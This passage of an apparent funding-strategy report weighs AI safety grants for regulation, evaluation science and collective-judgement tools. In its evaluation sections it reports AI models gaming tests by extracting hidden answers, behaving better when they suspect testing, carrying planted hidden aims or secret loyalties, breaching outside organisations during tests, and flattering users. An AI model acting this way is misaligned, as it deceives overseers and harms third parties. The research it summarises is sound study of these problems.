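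The problem could grow in Europe. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the European computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

A third worry is that people will stop writing things down. If any memo might reach a regulator, a company's lawyers may tell engineers to raise their concerns in conversation. The state laws add slightly to this incentive because they require a developer to summarise its assessments of internal use, so a developer that assesses less has less to report. A developer that can be fined for breaking its own plan also has a reason to promise less.

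Confidentiality partly addresses this problem. All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal use from their public records laws, and under the European code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the more confidential the reports are, the less the public can do with them. Minimum standards for what a developer must assess and record would probably work better, because failing to do so would then also be a violation.

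Perhaps the most serious objection is that nobody will act on what developers disclose. In all three states, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns in about 26 minutes. The European code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that nobody there had the job of following the frontier of AI development. The reply is that even if regulators do nothing, customers can refuse to buy, rivals can criticise, and journalists can compare a plan with what the company did. That works only if somebody reads the documents carefully, and only for the parts that are public.

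### What a funder can buy

*Drafting* may offer the most for the money, because states copy one another. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including its silence on power concentration. A better clause could spread in the same way. Four amendments look worth drafting:

- Developers report any theft of model weights, whether or not someone gets hurt.
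- They tell an organisation within 72 hours if one of their agents has entered its systems without permission.
- Their summaries of internal use list every model they have kept to themselves for more than three months, and who may use it.
- A legislative committee from more than one party receives those summaries too.

US foundations generally can't pay for lobbying on a particular bill, so they would fund the research and the model clauses and leave the campaign to others.

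*Monitoring* is cheap because there are so few companies to follow. Eight analysts at $250,000 each would cost $2 million a year. Each would cover about two of the 15 developers, reading everything they publish and looking for broken promises. The analysts couldn't see the confidential reports, so they would also need to press for useful public summaries. Judging the quality of the tests behind a published result takes different skills.

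*Litigation* is a limited option because only the state attorney general can sue to collect the main penalties in any of the three states. A nonprofit can supply evidence but can't bring the case itself. IAPP describes a White House executive order that aims to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits, and a funder could pay for briefs defending the laws in those cases.

*Whistleblower support* looks stronger, particularly against power concentration, because an employee can reveal what a developer leaves out of its reports. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, but it covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, not to journalists. If a covered employee sues and shows that the report contributed to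 a dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. If a chief executive asked an engineer to plant a secret loyalty, the engineer might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower section. The European code's drafters asked for a dedicated channel at the AI Office. A foundation could pay for lawyers to advise employees before they speak, and for living costs if they lose their jobs.

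### Five questions for a watchdog

Suppose the foundation considers a three-year, $6 million grant for an independent watchdog. The money would pay for eight staff. Some would check developers' disclosures against their conduct, some would advise whistleblowers, and some would draft amendments.

Someone who fears misalignment would value the checks on safety plans and want a broader definition of an incident. Someone who fears a coup would care most about the whistleblower protections and the clause on internal use, and would see little value in the present laws without them. Someone who fears bioterrorism might welcome pressure on developers to maintain their safeguards, but would note that the watchdog does nothing about textbooks, old models or DNA orders.

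The watchdog could do harm if it published a weakness before the developer had fixed it, or accidentally exposed an employee. It might also discourage disclosure by punishing the most open developers, since a company that publishes a detailed plan gives critics more to check. The watchdog should therefore report what companies leave out as well as the promises they break.

To match the equal split on every danger, the watchdog would have to do as much good against each one as $2 million of specialised work. Suppose, for simplicity, that its only lasting achievement would be the four amendments, and that it has a 10 per cent chance of getting them into law. The amendments would then have to do as much good against each danger as $20 million of specialised work. That seems plausible for power concentration, where $20 million is five times the only public grant round Hadshar knew of in 2025.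 It is possible for misalignment, if better incident reports reveal a fault that several companies share. It seems unlikely for misuse, because $20 million could pay for a lot of DNA screening. The watchdog therefore probably doesn't beat the split on every danger, though it would be a strong candidate for the power concentration share.

A small trial could change that verdict. For about $300,000, a few analysts could compare everything large developers have published under California's law with what they did, and send any violations to the attorney general. If a developer corrects a safeguard against weapons work as a result, the case under the misuse view would be much stronger. If the analysts find clear violations and neither the attorney general nor the companies respond within a year, the foundation should give the rest of the money to the specialists.

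## Evaluation science

The watchdog's analysts could check whether a developer had published its test results, as the law requires, but not whether the tests were any good. If a company reports that its model did badly on a virology test, the public should feel safer only if a dangerous model would have done well on it. Researchers in evaluation science try to find out whether a dangerous model would do well on such tests, and to design better tests where it wouldn't.

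### What a good test needs

Suppose a developer gives its newest model 100 multiple-choice questions about viruses. The model gets 40 right, a typical expert gets 60, and the developer concludes that the model couldn't help the four people in the rented laboratory.

The questions may measure the wrong thing. The group mainly needs someone to explain why an experiment failed, and a model could do that well even if it scored badly on the quiz. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property its designers want to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) adds that the test conditions should resemble those of real use and that the conclusions should follow from the results. A developer would have to justify several further steps before concluding from 40 right answers that the model would be no help to terrorists.

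A model may also be able to do more than it does in a test. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability. To do this, testers might let it search the web, give it more time, or use a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls for testers to report these choices, because the result can depend heavily on them.

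Chance also affects test scores. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 50 per cent. If it answered three of five correctly, the range would be roughly 15 to 95 per cent, and the developer would learn almost nothing from the test.

Finally, the result may not predict what happens when people use the model. One way to check is an *uplift study*, in which two groups of people attempt the same task, only one group with the model, and researchers compare how well they do. This measures what the developer cares about much more directly than a quiz does, but it is slower and more expensive.

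Even a very good test can miss rare behaviour. If a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 dangerous responses a day from a model that handles a million daily requests. People who want to misuse a model search for the requests that work, so the average rate is a poor guide to what they will find. In one competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Casper and Mindermann, who mention this competition, conclude that the worst behaviour seen in a test is a lower bound on the worst a model can do.

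### Three answers for one model

METR (2026) had trouble with several of these requirements at once when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model can complete with a 50% success rate.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The three ways METR could treat such attempts led to very different time horizons.

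| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| It discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Part of the difficulty is that its test suite has few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

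More tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but they wouldn't settle how to count the cheating. A model that breaks into the scoring system has failed the programming task but shown that it is good at breaking into systems. Someone testing whether it can do a programmer's job should probably count this as a failure, while someone testing whether it could escape its developer's controls might consider it the most important result.

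METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems reasonable, but the conclusion depends much less on METR's own measurement than a reader might expect.

### Which tests serve which view

The three advisers who endorsed "evaluation" each had a different test in mind, and researchers have made much more progress on some of these tests than others.

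| Danger | What the test should find out | Typical tests | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Can the model help someone do serious harm, and do its safeguards prevent this? | Virology and hacking tasks, uplift studies, attempts to get past refusals | Common, of varying quality |
| Misalignment | Does the model have aims its developers didn't intend, and could it hide them? | Staged opportunities to cheat or sabotage, audits for hidden aims | Active, but with serious doubts about validity |
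| Power concentration | Would the model help a small group take power, or does it secretly serve someone? | Requests for help with gaining power, audits for secret loyalties | A few papers, mostly from 2026 |

Some tests are useful under more than one view of the risk. Hacking tasks, for example, show both what criminals could do with a model and what the model could do if it tried to evade control. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and separately for sabotage and other signs of misalignment.

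An experiment at the same company gives some idea of what an audit for hidden aims can achieve. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would earn a high score from the automated system that rated its answers, even if users wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this aim. Three of them discovered it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's inner workings. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not discover it.

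One model and four teams are a very small sample, and an aim researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who sees only what customers see could easily miss a hidden aim. A grant for alignment audits may therefore achieve little unless a developer agrees to give auditors deeper access.

### Tests for secret loyalty

The same methods should in principle reveal a secret loyalty to an executive, but researchers have only begun to try. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the problem neglected and ask AI researchers to make it a priority. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) proposes research on preventing such loyalties, but it is only a rough note.

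*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes the most relevant experiment so far. Lamerton and Roger trained small open models to favour a particular party under narrow conditions. Auditors who could only exchange messages with the models couldn't reliably tell them from normal ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

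A real case also shows that test results can be hard to interpret. In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 noticed that it looked up Elon Musk's stated opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. An auditor who saw only the behaviour couldn't have told whether someone had built it in deliberately.

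A model could help with a power grab simply by doing what it is asked, even without a secret loyalty. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested how 24 models respond to requests to gain power or take it away. They knew of no earlier evaluation of this. On average, the models refused 3 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 24 per cent of requests to take it from someone else. The refusal rate was 41 per cent when the loser would be a whole society and 14 per cent when it would be an individual.

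These figures don't show that models would assist a coup more than half the time. Each request was a single message that described a goal but no method, and the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. Models that refused many requests about power also tended to refuse many unrelated ones, so the test partly measures general caution. The test also doesn't compare how a model treats its own company's chief executive with how it treats everyone else, which is what a funder who fears a coup would most want to know.

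Some work on power concentration exists, but most of it is less than a year old and none of it offers a standard test that a developer could run before a release. Evaluation therefore does not yet cover all three dangers. Because so little work exists on this one, a few million dollars could make a large difference.

### Models that notice the test

A test for hidden aims is of little use if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

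Apollo and OpenAI then altered that reasoning to see whether it affected behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* reports that covert behaviour increased when they suppressed thoughts about being in a test and decreased when they added such thoughts. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from awareness of being tested. According to Casper and Mindermann, Apollo found so much of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 that it concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

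How often models suspect they are being tested varies a lot between models and situations. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, looked at hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. Models seemed to suspect a test in 19 per cent of the trials with a single reply, but in only 6 per cent of those where they controlled a simulated robot step by step. Most of the suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the trials where it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others.

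If a model like that always suspected it was being tested during tests and never did in ordinary use, its test results would understate its rate of unsafe behaviour by more than a third. That assumption is extreme, and the comparison doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, since the tasks that looked like tests may also have been easier to handle safely. In one trial, the model guessed that it was being tested, decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured a liquid it suspected it should have refused to pour.

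*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also warns against assuming that awareness always matters. In the open models it studied, a model's ability to recognise a test was only weakly linked to whether it behaved differently. However, much of the evidence on behaviour comes from one model, and the most capable systems may differ.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid its misbehaviour so clumsily, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might worry more about a later model that appeared much better behaved, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether it had, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they don't get in an ordinary test before release.

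### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety test can also mislead by measuring general ability instead. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in the safety tests of the time. They combined 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one score for each model. They then measured how closely this score correlated with the models' results on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the capability score and the safety test ranked the models in exactly the same order.

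For MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions that researchers used as a measure of alignment, the correlation with capabilities was 0.79, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 between the capability tests themselves. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a larger model and announce this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

MT-Bench measures whether people like a model's answers, which has little to do with hidden aims, so this result doesn't discredit the audits described above. A high correlation with general ability can also be appropriate. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons should give higher scores to more capable models, because they are more dangerous. But it would be a mistake to present a test of general ability as a test of good intentions.

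*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 tests and found that those labelled with the same capability mostly agreed about which models were best, but those labelled with the same safety concept did not. This may be because safety concepts have many parts, and it doesn't prove that the tests are bad. But a funder who pays for a test of, say, "honesty" shouldn't assume that a model that passes it would pass another test with the same label.

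*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) removes the part of two rankings that general capability can predict, then checks whether the remainders still agree. A foundation could require this fairly cheap check from anyone it funds to build a safety test.

Funders could also ask for a measure of usefulness. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 tests of AI agents and found that 24 measured only safety. An agent that refuses to do anything might get a perfect score on such a test, even though it would be useless.

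### How evaluation can do harm

Tests can speed up AI progress. As *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes, benchmarks have traditionally served to maximise capability, and public rankings encourage developers to compete. If a foundation pays for 500 realistic tasks to find out whether AI can automate research, a developer could train its next model on similar tasks. Better elicitation carries the same risk, because a method that gets more out of a model in a test will often get more out of it in practical use.

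Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the tasks secret and publishing only the results. They can also choose questions that are less useful to developers. A test for secret loyalties does little to help a company make its model more capable, whereas a test of long software projects shows the company what to improve.

Testing can also harm outsiders directly. In 2026, agents under test entered the computer systems of real organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). To find out how dangerous an agent is, testers have to give it a chance to do something dangerous, and in these cases they didn't isolate it well enough. A grant for tests of hacking ability should therefore include money for containment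 and for someone who can stop the test.

False reassurance may be the most serious harm, because it can make a weak test worse than no test. Suppose 10 of 100 future models are dangerous and each would cause one disaster without extra safeguards. The developer normally uses safeguards that prevent half of these disasters, so five happen. Now suppose a test catches 30 per cent of the dangerous models, and the developer keeps those off the market but removes the extra safeguards from every model that passes. The other seven dangerous models then cause seven disasters. In this example, the test has to catch more than half of the dangerous models to reduce the number of disasters.

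If the developer keeps its safeguards, even the weak test reduces the number of disasters to 3.5. So the effect of the test depends partly on what the developer does after a good result. A funder could ask developers to commit in advance to keeping certain safeguards until a test reaches a stated level of reliability.

Developers can also draw conclusions that are too firm for their evidence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises Anthropic's report on the model as thorough but argues that some of its reassuring conclusions are overconfident. For instance, many of the AI systems that judged the model came from the same family and may have shared its blind spots. The critique doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

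Independent evaluators would help, but only if they are free to disagree in public. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of this review, and it considers such reviews reasonable for protecting trade secrets. It also says the public shouldn't regard its work as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on private information.

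### Decisions that tests changed

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up a major release because of a test result, at least for the time being, which is evidence that evaluations aren't only for show.

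This case also shows that a test can be useful long before the science is mature. A test that catches a model exceeding its permissions has found a real problem, even if it would have missed many others. A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because the model may have hidden the problem or the testers may have looked in the wrong place. Most doubts about validity and evaluation awareness concern good results, so evaluations are more reliable as a reason to stop than as a reason to go ahead.

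However, the decision is weak evidence of what a foundation's money would add. OpenAI ran the tests itself and could have ignored the result. Its agents had also caused embarrassing incidents earlier that summer, so it had other reasons to be careful.

Tests have also missed serious problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations failed to detect that an update to GPT-4o had made it agree too readily with users. The model then affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Broader tests might have prevented this.

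The known successes also help more under some views of the risk than others. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra are most relevant to misalignment, and Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview addressed misuse. It is hard to find a case in which a test led a developer to change its plans because of power concentration, which isn't surprising given how few tests for it exist.

### What experts would fund

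In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) report how 53 specialists rated technical research areas from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. *Importance* meant that solving the area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. *Tractability* meant that another $10 million over two years, a sum close to one share of the equal split, would lead to significant progress.

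| Area | Importance | Tractability | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14 to 15 |
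| Access control for AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Security of model weights | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |

The respondents thought security was about as important as evaluation, but that $10 million would achieve much less in security. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend spending grants below $10 million on evaluations and larger sums on coordinated security programmes over two to five years. This fits the earlier conclusion that a foundation cannot afford to secure an AI company.

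The exact ranking means very little. Multiplying the two scores puts weapons tests second among all the areas, but only three people rated their importance, and if one of them had given a score one point lower, weapons tests would have come fifth. The results for evaluation methods and hidden abilities are more reliable, since about 15 people rated each. Even so, respondents rated only areas they knew well, and people who work on evaluations may be too optimistic about them.

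The survey also covered only technical research on AI systems, so it can't show whether evaluation is a better choice than the alternatives in the equal split, DNA screening and lawyers who work on government contracts. One respondent worried that research on predicting new capabilities, the top-ranked area, might speed up progress in dangerous ones. Some evaluation work already has large donors. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, had granted $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks, so another test of that kind would probably add less than a test for secret loyalties.

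### Five questions for a blind audit

The foundation could build on the experiment by Marks and colleagues with a two-year, $3 million grant. One team would prepare 30 copies of an open model. Some would have a hidden aim of their own, some would be loyal to an imaginary chief executive, and some would conceal an ability to do a harmless laboratory task, which would stand in for weapons work. The rest would be normal. Several independent teams with different levels of access would then try to identify the altered copies. The grant would pay for the models, the auditors and a public report of how many secrets the auditors found with each method and how many false alarms they raised.

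Someone who fears misalignment would value this but ask whether planted aims resemble the ones that arise by accident. Someone who fears a coup would probably be the most enthusiastic, provided some of the loyalties were hard to trigger and the methods also worked on commercial models. For someone who fears bioterrorism, the benefit is less direct. A developer that discovers a concealed ability can strengthen its safeguards, but the four people in the laboratory might be using an open model that no longer has any.

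The project could do harm by teaching people how to plant a secret loyalty. The team could publish its results but not its training methods, and lend the altered models only to vetted researchers. A developer could also advertise a clean audit as proof of safety, so each method's failure rate should appear alongside any result that relies on it.

To match the equal split, the audit would have to do as much good against each danger as $1 million of specialised work. That seems likely for power concentration, where hardly anyone has tested the available methods, and plausible for misalignment. It seems unlikely for misuse, because the same $1 million could go to DNA screening, which would hinder the four people whichever model they used. The officers for misalignment and power concentration could instead pay $1.5 million each for the audit, without drawing on the misuse budget.

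Before they do, a $300,000 pilot with six models could show whether the idea works. If auditors with full access can't find the planted loyalties, developers have nothing reliable to adopt yet, and the money should go to basic research on detection. If the auditors find most of them but no developer will let outsiders examine a commercial model in the same way, the foundation should spend the rest on getting that access. The conclusion about misuse would change if the pilot revealed concealed abilities that the usual tests had missed and a developer agreed to delay its next release until it had checked for them.

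## Better collective judgement

Test results and disclosures reduce risk only if someone understands and acts on them. If auditors find a secret loyalty in a commercial model, a legislator may think they are exaggerating, reporters may miss the story, and the company's board may accept the chief executive's explanation. Work on collective judgement is meant to make such failures less likely.

### What funders pay for

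Some of the money goes to AI tools that help people find out what is true through forecasting, fact-checking or policy analysis. For example, Coefficient Giving supported *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), and Schmidt Sciences helped pay for *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI discovers useful information. Other tools help people reach agreement by mediating public discussions, supporting negotiations or checking that countries keep to a treaty.

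Funders can also support institutions, such as expert panels and technical staff in government, which both camps in the Asterisk Magazine essay wanted. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected residents study an issue and make recommendations. In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held one on its own use of AI. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, 29 residents worked for about 40 hours over three weekends. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such deliberative processes worldwide.

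| Work | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Warns when AI may soon be able to evade control | Warns which attacks AI is about to make easier | Shows who is about to pull far ahead |
| Fact-checking and policy analysis | Exposes weak safety claims | Helps officials choose between safeguards | Lets courts and reporters check what powerful people tell them |
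| Deliberation and negotiation | Helps rivals agree to slow down | Helps countries agree on controls for dangerous materials | Helps a majority organise against a small group |
| Panels, assemblies and technical staff | Gives officials someone who can question a developer's evidence | Speeds up the response to a new threat | Gives officials advice that doesn't come from the companies |

Each of these routes has several steps. A forecast that AI will soon help with a new kind of weapon prevents harm only if an official sees it, believes it, has the authority to respond, and chooses a response that works.

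### The case for speeding up the tools

In 2025 Forethought argued that people who work on catastrophic risks should put much more effort into AI applications that help society deal with those risks. These included tools that help people see problems coming, tools that help them coordinate, and tools for particular dangers, such as automated alignment research. A misalignment officer could fund the last kind from her own budget.

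The argument is mainly about timing. Companies will probably build most of the valuable tools eventually, so a funder may speed one up by only a few months. But when AI is improving quickly, a few months could determine whether governments get good forecasts of a danger before AI creates it. A funder could collect training data, design tests for developers to compete on, or make a tool easier to use. Unlike slowing AI development, this doesn't require rivals to agree. Forethought suggested that perhaps 30 per cent of people in the field should already be focusing on such applications.

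Hadshar has a more specific reason to want them. Almost nobody wants a handful of people to run the world, but she said in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that others may not notice in time to stop it. AI could change the world faster than people can follow, and those with the best systems would understand events better than everyone else and could deliberately confuse them. She also expects competition to favour AI for research and warfare over AI that helps people make sense of what is happening.

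If Hadshar had to pick one area of work on power concentration, she would pick better collective judgement, because it helps against sudden coups, the slow concentration of wealth, and other risks from AI. She would especially like courts, legislatures and investigative journalists to have excellent AI systems. But she is more confident about the general aim than about any particular project.

### Forecasts that match the experts

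AI forecasting has improved quickly. The forecasting website Metaculus ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which ten professional forecasters and the best AI systems answered the same 99 questions. The AI systems couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts and compared the two teams on a scale where zero means they did equally well. The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win may have been luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every AI system in the 2026 tournament.

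In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so its comparison relies on statistical extrapolation. It plans a new round this autumn. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had pointed out that superforecasters were still clearly ahead on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment had an interest in saying this because it sells superforecasters' predictions. By July, one AI system ranked above superforecasters on those questions too. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial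 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

It is less clear how well AI answers the questions that matter most to a funder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* identifies several gaps:

- Officials need to know what will happen *if* they adopt a policy. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.
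- A good conditional forecast can still mislead. Countries with strict AI laws might have more AI accidents, because accidents lead to laws. An accurate forecast of that pattern would be no reason to reject a law.
- The best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, which Astral Codex Ten counts among their failures.
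- Nobody can quickly check a forecast about the next 50 years.

Forecasters have made similar underestimates before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters expected much slower progress on a mathematics benchmark than occurred.

Investors already pay for accuracy on ordinary questions. Hindustan Times reports that a developer behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. A foundation would probably add more by funding work on conditional questions and AI progress, or by helping officials use the forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that figuring out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate.

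### Help with reaching agreement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on AI mediation, which involved 5,734 people in the UK. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI then drafted many group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose a winner by treating the predicted rankings as votes. The members criticised the statement and the AI revised it.

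People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI but not in groups that talked without a mediator. Tessler and colleagues found the same pattern in an online citizens' assembly that reflected the UK population.

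A preference of 56 per cent is only a small advantage over human mediators, but the AI took seconds rather than minutes, so it could in principle serve far more people. Some of the same researchers acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that relatively little empirical work has examined how well such tools perform. They also note that their system tended to give minority views too much weight after the round of criticism.

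A group can agree on something false. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested accuracy by asking groups to choose between candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. Without help, 32.6 per cent of groups got it right. With an AI facilitator, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 per cent) did, and a second version of the facilitator had the same result. The odds of a correct choice were about 2.7 times as high with either version as without help, but that estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28.

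Another experiment was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money between charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups already agreed, but they did change where the money went. One shifted it towards an animal welfare charity, apparently through things as simple as how it summarised the discussion. Participants still strongly preferred having a facilitator. This should worry anyone who fears power concentration, because whoever supplied a popular facilitator to a thousand assemblies could influence all of them, even by accident.

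AI mediation may also change who takes part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion with an AI facilitator, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An assembly on AI policy that used an AI facilitator might therefore lose many of the sceptics it most needs to hear from.

Even with a fair and popular mediator, participants have to read and think for themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that their attention still limits how many people can deliberate well. Participants' recommendations also need to reach somebody who can use them, and Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation.

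### The tools that inform can also persuade

A chatbot that is good at explaining a policy may also be good at persuading people to support it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how much each persuader changed opinions, compared with a neutral chat on another subject.

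| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

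The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

This is a serious problem for the claim that better AI tools are robust. A company could use the same methods to defeat a transparency law, and a criminal could use them to run scams. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI might persuade the people auditing it. Whoever builds the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems will argue for, and so could gain power even if everyone has equal access to them.

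There are some reasons for optimism. Small charities could use cheap persuasion to compete with richer rivals, and people might learn something if the claims are true. The AI's effect on people's attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, as was any effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. But even a short-lived effect can help a campaign just before a vote.

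Fact-checking tools could counter false claims, but they face the same difficulty. Earlier experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that chatbots can talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. If users can't tell which is happening, they depend on the honesty of whoever runs the tool. One remedy is to require approval from people who usually disagree. The social network X does this with Community Notes, which appear under a post only if users who have rated past notes differently find them helpful. That makes it harder for one side to control the notes, though both sides can still make the same mistake.

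A funder could also pay for tools that make claims easier to check. Such a tool might give five claims with sources instead of 37 claims without them, and show the best evidence against its own answer. It would probably be less persuasive, and a company competing for users might not want to build it. The funder would have to test whether people judge better with it.

### Who gets the advice first

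Good strategic advice is most valuable to people who can act on it quickly. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, hedge funds are the quickest to buy AI forecasts. Mantic, a forecasting startup, has worked for the British government and gives a large American company forecasts of how regulation might develop. A company with such forecasts could prepare its lobbying on a bill before a small charity has heard of it.

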